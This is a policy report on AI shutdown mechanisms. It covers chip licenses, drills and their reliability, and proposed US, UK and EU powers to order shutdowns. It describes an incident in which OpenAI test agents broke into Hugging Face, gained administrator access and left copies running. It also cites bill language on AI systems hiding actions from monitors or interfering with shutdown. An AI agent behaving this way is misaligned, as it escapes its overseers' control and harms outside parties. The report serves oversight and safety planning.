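Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, opposes kill switches altogether. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by the company's chief security officer, David Reber, calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber points out that Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. He cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

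Part of Reber's argument does not apply to operating licenses. He attacks controls that can disable a chip without its user's knowledge, while an operating license would be public and the owner would have to apply for it. CNAS also wants these mechanisms primarily on data center chips, which would leave out most scanners. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), a proposal for flexible controls in AI hardware, includes an option to require licenses only for computations of a certain size. Reber's comparison with a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake is harder to answer, because the owner of a licensed chip would need someone else's continued consent to use it.

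A license also covers a whole chip, whatever is running on it. Cloud companies regularly move work between chips, so if a regulator let the licenses lapse on chips that had served a dangerous model, it might stop unrelated work that had since moved onto them, such as a bank's fraud checks. The 2025 design mentions licenses that permit only specific model weights, but leaves them to future work.

A thief who stole the regulator's licensing key could issue unlimited licenses, which would defeat the switch but leave the hospitals running. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware key would be more dangerous to the hospitals, because the thief could make altered firmware look genuine and disable any chip that installed it. If the regulator lost every copy of its own key, no chip could renew its license. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

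Mistakes are probably a greater risk than theft. In December 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to the British phone company O2, and millions of customers lost mobile data for most of a day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and banks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an option for chips to slow down instead of stopping when their license expires. That would make mistakes less disruptive, but it could also let a dangerous model keep running slowly.

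Several regulators could share the power to sign licenses. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of them. If any two of three regulators can issue a license, a thief with one key can't issue any, and a single regulator can't stop the chips by losing a key or refusing to sign.

The 2025 design wires the public key permanently into the circuit, so nobody, including the regulator, can replace it. If the matching private key leaked, every chip made with that public key would accept forged licenses for the rest of its life. Using different keys for different batches limits the damage.

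### Owners who attack their own chips

Whoever holds a chip can try to bypass its cut-off. CNAS acknowledges that designers of commercial security features don't usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access. An owner might load old firmware that lacks the license check, tamper with the meter, or disturb the voltage at the right moment to make the chip skip the check.

In 2021, Nvidia put a software limit on some graphics cards to make them less attractive for mining cryptocurrency. Petrie suggests this limit was probably harder to build than a license, yet within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed it from one card model. A similar mistake in licensing firmware could do lasting damage, because owners could keep the flawed version and never update.

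An attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of security blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them, and most circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the features on the newest chips. This could well make it impractical to unlock 10,000 or more chips, the scale the design is aimed at, but someone running a stolen model might need only a few dozen. Nobody has built such a chip, so the claim rests on Petrie's own analysis. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against state-level attackers as an open problem.

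As a cheaper intermediate step, CNAS suggests designing chips so that tampering leaves permanent traces, and sending inspectors to look for them. This works only where inspectors can get access to the chips.

### Buyers who may refuse

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that even an unproven shutdown switch could reduce foreign sales. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with American export limits. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed sales to resume, PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown features in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied it. Chinese authorities then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20.

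In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column on technological sovereignty, Sharma (2026) finds no widely documented case in which a major chipmaker admitted disabling chips already in use over an export violation. But a license would give its issuer the power to disable them. Allies might object to that power as much as rivals, as the British reaction to the suspension of Fable 5 suggests. Sharing the signing keys with the buyers' governments might reassure them, but it would also give them a say in whether a shutdown happens.

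Supporters reply that buyers have few alternatives, since a handful of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. CNAS also proposed letting companies that build in the security features sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. That bargain has become harder to offer. Nvidia told investors in late 2026 to expect no revenue from China, and Congress is preparing a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

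### American bills would locate chips, not stop them

Reuters reported that in 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and other members introduced that May, kept the tracking but not the block on starting up. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the act would show where chips are but couldn't disable diverted ones.

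As drafted, the act would allow inspections, companies' own declarations, or an electronic location check. In the electronic check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the server. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip appear farther away. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports these checks, says they can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and need only a software update.

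The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. But on November 30 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software reports which chips a company has and where they are, but it only reads data, so it can't stop a chip. Reber had defended Nvidia's tools as optional and under the customer's control, but this one is no longer optional for those cloud companies.

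By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for decades.

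Location checks could support a licensing scheme, because a regulator could refuse to renew the license of a chip found in the wrong country. Foster intends to propose licenses again in 2027, and each advanced processor would have to verify its license before connecting. If chips check only then, withholding a license won't stop those already running, since a data center chip can work for months between restarts. To stop them, the scheme would also need licenses that expire while the chips are working.

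## Testing whether a shutdown would work

Nobody can test a licensed chip until somebody builds one, but developers can already test their stop commands. They need to, because a broken stop command can go unnoticed until somebody tries to use it, whereas customers complain within minutes when a chatbot fails. A stop command can break when an engineer renames a group of servers without updating the shutdown script, or when the night contact at a cloud partner changes jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI needed to stop a run and learned that its automatic stop didn't work.

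*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from a Georgetown University research center, notes that refineries and chemical plants have standardized emergency shutdown systems. It also lists what an official needs to know before ordering an AI shutdown, including how anyone will verify that it worked. Plant operators have long found out most of this about their own systems in advance, by testing them on a schedule.

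### From a meeting to a surprise drill

An AI developer can build up to a realistic test in five steps. Each step costs more than the last, so it makes sense to fix the faults each one reveals before paying for the next.

| Test | What it can prove | What it leaves open | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | The plan names a person for every decision, and everyone agrees who it is | Whether any command works | Estimated time for each step; questions nobody could answer |
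| Test of one component | One command, key or phone number works by itself | Whether the parts work together | Time to halt; copies that survived or restarted |
| Halt of a fraction of live traffic | The command works on real servers with real customers | Whether the system copes when everybody loses access | Requests that reappeared elsewhere; services broken |
| Full halt in a quiet period | Every known copy stops, and the service can come back | Whether staff would give the order in time | Time to halt, copies missed, services broken, time to restore |
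| Unannounced drill | Staff notice an alert, believe it and act on it | Whether they would recognize an unfamiliar emergency | Time until someone reads the alert, gives the order and completes the halt |

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through how they would respond to an invented one. The organizer might say it is 5 a.m. on a Sunday, a monitor has flagged an agent attacking another company, and the cloud partner's emergency contact isn't answering. The exercise takes an afternoon and often turns up basic gaps, such as two managers who each think the other must approve a shutdown. People's time estimates are guesses, but they are worth recording to compare with the times measured in later tests.

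Component tests use real equipment. Engineers can cancel a small training job with automatic recovery turned on and check that it stays stopped, revoke one server's access to the weights, or call the cloud partner's emergency number and time the response. They can automate many of these tests to run every night. If a component passes its test 300 nights in a row, that is strong evidence about that component but little evidence about the others.

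To test with live traffic, the developer can refuse 1 percent of real requests for the model, or close one small region for ten minutes. Some customers' software will retry, and some will switch to another region. If the refused requests move to a neighboring region, the halt has failed, even though the closed region shows no activity. A small test also understates the load that a full halt puts on the gateways. If every customer's software retries three times after an error, refusing 1 percent of requests adds only 3 percent to gateway traffic, but refusing all of them quadruples it.

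A full test stops every copy the developer controls, including those on partner clouds, in internal tools and in the queue of batch requests, and then restarts them. A model with customers worldwide has no quiet hour for this, but if it earns $10 billion a year, 30 minutes offline would cost at most about $570,000 in sales. A guarantee of 99.9 percent uptime allows about 43 minutes of outage a month, which could fit one such test. Customers with safety-critical uses need a warning and a fallback first. A full test costs least just before release, when the model is already on its production servers but has no customers. Developers would still have to repeat it later, once other companies have built services on the model. They can test halting a training run during planned maintenance, when the chips would be idle anyway.

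In an unannounced drill, the organizer sends the on-call staff a realistic alert without telling them it is a test. The drill measures how long people take to verify the alert and decide what to do, whereas the earlier tests mostly measure how fast a command takes effect. Verifying and deciding probably took up much of the five and a half hours between OpenAI's July 19 alert and the first stopped run. The organizer can limit the damage by pointing the stop command at an isolated copy of the service. But staff who know that drills never affect customers may issue the command more readily than they would in an emergency, so some drills should stop live traffic.

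Surprise drills can be mistaken for real emergencies. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill at a change of shift. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also said that it was not a drill. One employee took it for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had never prepared one. An AI developer should therefore agree on a phrase that ends a drill at once, have someone outside the drill watch for real alerts, and test the command that cancels a shutdown as carefully as the one that starts it.

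### Four measurements

Every drill that touches real systems should record the time to halt, the number of copies missed, the services broken and the time to restore, so that the developer can compare one year with the next.

Staff should time each step of the shutdown separately, from the first alert to the last confirmed stop. They should take the times from system logs, because people under pressure remember them badly.

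The number of model copies a shutdown missed is the hardest result to measure, because the inventory doesn't show copies that were never listed. Gulf News warns businesses that connected services may still be carrying out earlier instructions when the dashboard shows no activity. Engineers should check the halt against records that don't depend on the inventory, such as each rack's power draw, cloud bills and logs of who has read the weights.

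The organizer can also plant copies of a harmless model on servers missing from the inventory and see how many the staff find. Suppose they find eight of ten planted copies and 40 real copies that nobody had listed. If real copies are as easy to find as planted ones, the 40 are about 80 percent of all unlisted real copies, and roughly ten more are still running. This estimate is rough and could be too low, because forgotten copies may be harder to find than recently planted ones.

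To count the services that broke, the developer has to ask its larger customers what stopped working, including in products they resell, and how long they took to notice. Staff should also check a sample of the tasks that agents left unfinished, such as half-made changes to customer records.

Restore time runs from the decision to restart until the service handles its normal load. A developer that has never restored a model from a full halt doesn't know whether that takes an hour or three days, and people who don't know will hesitate to stop the model.

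### How often to test

Engineers describe the reliability of a safety device by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when somebody needs it. For a stop command that can break without anyone noticing, the average is roughly

PFD ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The failure rate is the number of hidden failures a year. Multiplying it by the time between tests gives the approximate chance that the command breaks before the next test. The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half that time.

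If a stop command develops a hidden failure once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year, testing it yearly leaves a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2, or 10 percent. Testing it quarterly reduces the PFD to 2.5 percent. The lowest grade in the international standards for industrial safety systems covers devices with a PFD between 1 and 10 percent, so a stop command tested yearly would barely qualify.

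The rate of 0.2 is an assumption, since no developer has published a failure rate for its shutdown systems. The true rate may be much higher, because developers constantly change their software. At one hidden failure a year, the shutdown command would be broken about 4 percent of the time with monthly tests and more than a third of the time with yearly tests. If most failures come from software changes, running the component tests after every change will catch more of them than testing on any fixed schedule.

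The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose quarterly component tests catch 80 percent of hidden failures and only the yearly full halt catches the rest. The PFD is then

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 2% + 2% = 4%

One-fifth of failures can be found only by a full halt, and these contribute as much to the chance that a shutdown fails as all the others combined. This is a reason to stop everything at least once a year, even if the nightly tests never fail.

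### Two ways to stop

A developer can reduce the PFD further with two independent stop commands, either of which is enough by itself. One might close the gateways and the other shut down the servers that run the model. If the two failed independently and the developer tested both once a year, the PFD would be about 0.2² ÷ 3, or 1.3 percent. The divisor is 3 because the risk that each command is broken rises between tests, so both risks are highest just before the next test.

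In practice, one cause often breaks both. The commands may depend on the same login system, or one engineer may make the same mistake in each. If a tenth of failures hit both commands, the PFD is

(0.9 × 0.2)² ÷ 3 + 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 1.1% + 1.0% ≈ 2%

Shared failures account for almost half of that, although they are only a tenth of all failures. Quarterly tests reduce the PFD to about 0.3 percent, and shared failures then account for nearly 80 percent of it. At that point the developer would gain more by making the commands less alike, with separate credentials and teams, than by testing more often.

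If the developer still tests each command once a year, but schedules the two tests six months apart and checks the other command whenever one fails, the PFD falls from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent.

### What a clean record proves

Companies will want to cite successful drills as evidence that a shutdown would work, but a run of successes can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a shutdown fails in a fraction p of drills, the chance of n successful drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5 percent.

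| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed with quarterly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 75 years |

A shutdown that fails one time in five could therefore still pass every quarterly drill for three years. No developer will run 299 full halts of the same system, and the system will have changed several times before the twelfth. Only component tests can give a developer hundreds of results. A regulator should look at those results and at the record of the few full halts, which show whether the components work together.

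A single failure shows that a stop can fail, which a series of clean runs might have hidden, but it doesn't give a precise failure rate. When the engineers' stop test failed once in ten runs, the true failure rate could have been anywhere between about 0.3 and 45 percent.

These limits also assume that drills resemble emergencies. Twelve successful drills on quiet mornings, with everyone warned, provide very little evidence that a shutdown would work on a Sunday night when an intruder has taken over some of the servers.

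### Reactors, trading firms and an oil well

Frequent testing of the shutdown systems at nuclear plants can find some faults and miss others. A reactor trip stops the reaction by cutting power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core. Many American plants have two breakers in series, so opening either one cuts the power. On February 25, 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, neither breaker opened when the automatic signal came. An operator stopped the reactor by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators then found that both breakers had also failed to respond to the automatic signal three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment as the signal.

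The same part was worn and poorly maintained in both breakers, which is the kind of shared failure that the 10 percent in the calculation represents. The manual button worked because it also triggered a second release mechanism in each breaker. Afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants like Salem to connect the automatic signal to that second mechanism too, and to test the two mechanisms separately. American plants typically test the breakers every few months, one set at a time, while a bypass keeps the reactor running. Before restarting after refueling, they also measure how long the rods take to drop, usually around two seconds. An AI developer could similarly build a bypass that lets it test one gateway without losing service, and time a full halt before each release.

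Trading firms learned from Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, how much money a firm can lose when it isn't prepared to stop its systems. On August 1, 2012, Knight was using new software to send its orders to the exchanges, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the eight servers. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The server sent millions of unwanted orders, and in 45 minutes Knight made about four million trades and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

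According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. Its staff tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading, and at one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then malfunctioned too. Returning to an earlier version is normally one of the safer measures short of shutdown, but here it made the damage worse because nobody had tested the old version with the new orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts.

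Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. They must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must test their emergency arrangements every year. An AI law could make similar demands, but a trading firm can check with the exchange within seconds that its orders were cancelled, while an AI developer has no such outside record of the copies of its models.

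The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico had tested its blowout preventer, an emergency stack of valves and blades on the seabed that can cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Rules at the time required weekly function tests and a pressure test every two weeks. But when the well blew out on April 20, 2010, the blades failed to seal it. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed for 87 days.

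After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that there were wiring faults in both control units of the automatic system meant to close the blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. In one unit, the fault had drained a battery and disabled the unit. The other probably worked only because a weak battery cancelled out its faulty wiring. The board thinks the blades closed that night, but that pressure had already bent the pipe out of their path, so they punctured it without sealing the well. Other investigators disagree about when the blades closed. The routine tests had not checked each control unit separately or tried the blades on an off-center pipe in a flowing well. A developer that tests its stop command only on healthy servers, with the login system working and no agents running, makes the same mistake.

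### What AI developers have shown

Large technology companies know how to run realistic drills. Since 2006 Google has deliberately caused failures in its systems to see how staff and software respond, and Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours. These exercises test whether a service keeps running when parts of it fail. A shutdown drill tests whether the service stops when ordered to, but it needs much the same tools and staff.

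The most direct public evidence on AI drills is a survey. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology asked developers which of five emergency measures they had in place:

- the ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year
- the ability to restrict a model's features quickly, also with a test in the past year
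- at least one full live emergency drill in the past year
- a written plan with a trigger, a named commander and staff on duty at all hours
- round-the-clock contacts at government agencies

None of these is a full shutdown. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed to have run a live drill. It ticked all five boxes but gave no details, and the survey relies on the companies' own answers. The index's reviewers credited Z.ai with some useful preparation for incidents but gave it a D− overall. The company has not published a safety framework.

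OpenAI wrote its own answer instead of ticking the survey's boxes. It said it could roll back models globally and restrict their functions, and that it had formal plans with on-call staff. It named no drill, and cited its return to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 as evidence. That rollback is better evidence than a drill in one respect, because customers were using the model. But it took about 24 hours, twice the survey's limit, and happened more than a year before the index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert about the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack in July, and they let the run continue.

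Anthropic answered with links to its policies. Its October 2024 safety policy had promised exercises to prepare for incidents such as a serious flaw in a deployed model, but the company doesn't seem to have published any results. Both companies had given much the same answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier. Google DeepMind and Meta returned the 2026 survey, but the published table shows no answer from either to this question. The reviewers also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executive approval. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey.

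No frontier developer has published the result of a full shutdown drill or said how many copies it missed in any drill, and there is no public account of an independent observer watching one. The companies may run drills privately, and publishing some details would help an attacker. But the four measurements would reveal little of use to an attacker, especially if the developer published them after fixing the faults.

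Governments have rehearsed even less in public. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, the first with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Participants practiced sharing information about attacks, not ordering a shutdown. China is extending its national emergency system to advanced AI, but its concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). There is no public record of any government rehearsing an order to shut down a frontier model with the company that runs it.

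### Drills before an emergency or checks after one

*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a 2026 amendment (NC12) proposed to a UK cybersecurity bill, would let ministers order shutdowns. It would also require regulations that make data center operators hold "regular emergency exercises" to ensure that they can safely receive and carry out such an order. Failing to comply would be an offence. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early June.

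Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives lists as H.R. 9917, doesn't mention drills. The government would check a company's shutdown capability only after ordering a shutdown. The company would then confirm that it had complied, and the secretary of homeland security would have to verify this by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

| | NC12 | H.R. 9917 |
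|---|---|---|
| When somebody finds a broken switch | In a regular exercise | In an emergency, unless the company tests voluntarily |
| Who must act | Data center operators | Companies that offer the model and earn enough from it |
| Who checks the result | Not specified | The secretary of homeland security |
| What the public learns | Not specified | Possibly very little, since the bill exempts nonpublic submissions from disclosure laws |

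A simple calculation supports the British approach. If a switch develops an average of 0.2 hidden faults a year and nobody tests it, there is a 63 percent chance that it is broken after five years. Under the American bill, the government might well discover that the switch is broken during the first real emergency. It couldn't order a practice shutdown, because its power applies only after an incident that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

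NC12 also has gaps. It doesn't define "regular", and an operator might satisfy it by answering a test call and switching off one hall. Data center operators also can't stop copies of a model at other companies' sites, so even perfect exercises at every data center wouldn't show that the developer can find and stop every copy. The American bill puts the duty on a company that can usually act on the model itself, and its forensic review could find copies that the company had missed. A good law could combine the two approaches by requiring the developer and each of its cloud partners to carry out a full halt every year, with an official present to receive the four measurements. The secretary could perhaps achieve part of this without a new law, by ruling that a company doesn't "maintain" a capability it never tests.

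California may go further than either. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, with independent and ongoing verification that they work, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. The recommendations came out in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a requirement for "verified risk-containment protocols", and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The recommendations are not binding, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes, and the legislature would have to turn them into law. Any such law should specify what counts as a demonstration, because a company could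 otherwise offer anything from a slide presentation to a live shutdown.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they test. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they can keep working with them. The experts therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors rather than let companies hire their own. This pressure is a particular problem in drills, because an auditor who wants to be invited back may accept a date that suits the company and a short list of model copies. The auditor should be able to choose the time of the drill and plant a few copies without telling the company where they are.

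## Who may order a shutdown, and how it ends

A drill can show that a company can stop its model, but it doesn't settle who may force a stop when the company disagrees. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a power borrowed from export-control law to force such a stop on Anthropic. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's article, the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. Legislators in Washington and London have drafted such frameworks, and the European Union already has one.

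### Four powers compared

Members of the House introduced the two main American proposals on the same day, July 23, 2026. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) covers both the power to order a shutdown and the duty to prepare for one. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a wider bill on safety policies, transparency and outside auditing, and its section 8 covers emergency orders. Neither had become law by early December. Opponents blocked another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in the Senate in September.

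In Britain, NC12 would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" through regulations. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which include nearly all frontier models. Its enforcement power took effect on August 2, 2026, and is the only power in the table that already exists.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | NC12 | EU AI Act |
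|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security | A secretary of state (cabinet minister) | European Commission |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped compromise important computer systems, with a catastrophic risk | A breach of the act, or an evaluation that finds a serious systemic risk |
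| What it can stop | Inference, access or the whole system; training is unclear | Development, deployment and internal use | Data centers, and AI systems they make available | Supply of the model in the EU |
| How long | No limit | 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No limit | No limit |
| Appeal | To the same secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | To an officer the secretary chooses; no court can halt the first order | High Court, but only against enforcement action | EU courts |
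| Proof of compliance | The company confirms and the secretary verifies | None | None specified | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| Restart | No procedure | The order must state what would end it | Incident report and repairs before the data center reopens | The Commission can make a company's promises binding |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | A criminal offence, with no stated penalty | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

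The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of covered incident. In the first, someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. In the second, the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the fourth, it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

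Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary must wait until one of the four events has happened, though only the third requires any harm. The commerce secretary could act earlier under the FRONTIER Act, but only to prevent a disaster. If a developer's own tests show that a model on sale can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, none of the four events has happened yet. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore gives nobody the power to intervene, but the FRONTIER Act probably does. If a monitor detects a model hiding its actions and no disaster is in sight, only the AI Kill Switch Act applies.

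The order against Fable 5 would probably have failed both tests. Users being able to get around the safeguards doesn't mean the model was pursuing its own goal. And if weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic reported, it is hard to see how Fable 5 created an imminent billion-dollar risk.

The bills also differ in scope. The AI Kill Switch Act does not list halting training among the actions that companies must prepare for. But the secretary may order any "proportionate" action, which "may include" those on the list, so an order to halt a training run might be lawful even though the company had no duty to prepare for it. The FRONTIER Act names development explicitly. Its orders also cover, by default, modified versions of the named model, models that a developer trained on it, and the company's affiliates. Such an order would have covered the leftover checkpoint that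 OpenAI found days after it thought the whole model family had stopped.

NC12 is narrower than its supporters suggest. Under the UK Parliament text, an emergency must involve an AI system that a data center makes available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, and that system must already have contributed to a security or operational failure. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, as saying that the clause would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but a secret model in training would meet neither condition. The clause would also have no effect until a minister wrote the regulations.

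Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, notes that the Act's Article 55 requires continuous risk management but contains no red button, which makes the Commission's power easy to miss. The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can act first in an urgent case, and it consults a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model.

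### The Hugging Face breach as a test

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This may exclude the best-known case of agents escaping control, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the breach can't have prompted the testing exclusion.

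OpenAI's lawyers could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that other companies' live servers do not qualify. But the bill never defines "other structured testing", so a company can claim that exclusion without showing that it controlled anything. The government's reading seems to fit the exclusion's purpose better, which is to let developers provoke bad behavior safely. A simpler rule would exclude a test only while its effects stay inside the developer's test environment.

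The ambiguity matters more for the report that should come before an order than for the order itself. The secretary could issue an order and argue about the wording later, since an appeal doesn't suspend the order. But each company judges for itself whether it has had an incident it must report within 15 days, and a company that calls the event a test may report nothing.

Even a prompt report could come too late for the secretary to stop an attack. If OpenAI had treated the July 5 takeover of its internal software service as a covered incident, its report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On that same day, OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. The secretary could hardly have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack while it was going on, but an order could still have sped up the search for the remaining copies or kept the tests from resuming.

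The FRONTIER Act covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and it doesn't exempt tests. The breach fits that description, but replacing credentials and rebuilding servers costs far less than the act's $1 billion threshold. The commerce secretary would have had to base an order on what the agents might do next. On July 19 they were still gaining administrator access inside OpenAI, which might have been enough for a provisional order, since that needs only a preliminary basis. The order could have covered the internal tests, where the danger was.

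NC12 would not have applied, because the agents came from an internal test and not from a service that a British data center offered to the public. The Commission could not have stopped the test directly either, because the AI Act mostly does not cover research and testing until a company puts a model on the market.

### Appealing against an order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours after receiving a shutdown order, weekends included, to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and if he or she doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and the model stays off in the meantime unless the judges suspend the order.

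American aviation law uses the same two deadlines, but a separate agency hears the challenge. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes an airline's certificate as an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board must rule within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the revocation does not take effect until the airline's appeal is over. Lieu's bill could copy this by sending the petition to a small independent panel, which would need technical staff cleared to read secret evidence.

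Under the FRONTIER Act, no court can stop a provisional order before the secretary has issued a final one. The company can ask for a hearing, but the secretary appoints the officer who runs it. The secretary must first warn the company and let it fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. A model could be off for up to 45 days before any judge may intervene. For a model that earns $10 billion a year, that is about $1.2 billion in lost sales, not counting customers' losses.

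A company might therefore be tempted to ignore an order. The same model earns about $27 million a day, more than the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million daily penalty and far more than the FRONTIER Act's $10 million for a single violation. Fines this large don't deter a company that thinks it can win in court later. The possibility of prison under the FRONTIER Act is more likely to persuade the company's executives. It applies to anyone who has actual notice of the order and willfully breaks it or induces someone else to. Under Lieu's bill, the attorney general can ask a court to intervene, and executives who defied the court would risk punishment for contempt.

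Customers have even fewer rights, because Lieu's bill lets only the company under the order petition or go to the appeals court. A business like Legion LegalTech, the Fable 5 customer that sued in June, would have to find another legal route. California's law on mobile shutdowns, by contrast, lets anyone who lost service challenge the decision.

NC12 requires ministers to inform a data center of its right to go to the High Court when they use their enforcement powers, such as closing the premises, but it does not mention a right to challenge the original direction. Its supporters probably did not intend this gap, which would leave an operator that obeyed at once to rely on ordinary judicial review. Where the High Court has power, it can cancel or change the requirements and award compensation, which neither American bill provides for.

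### Bringing a model back

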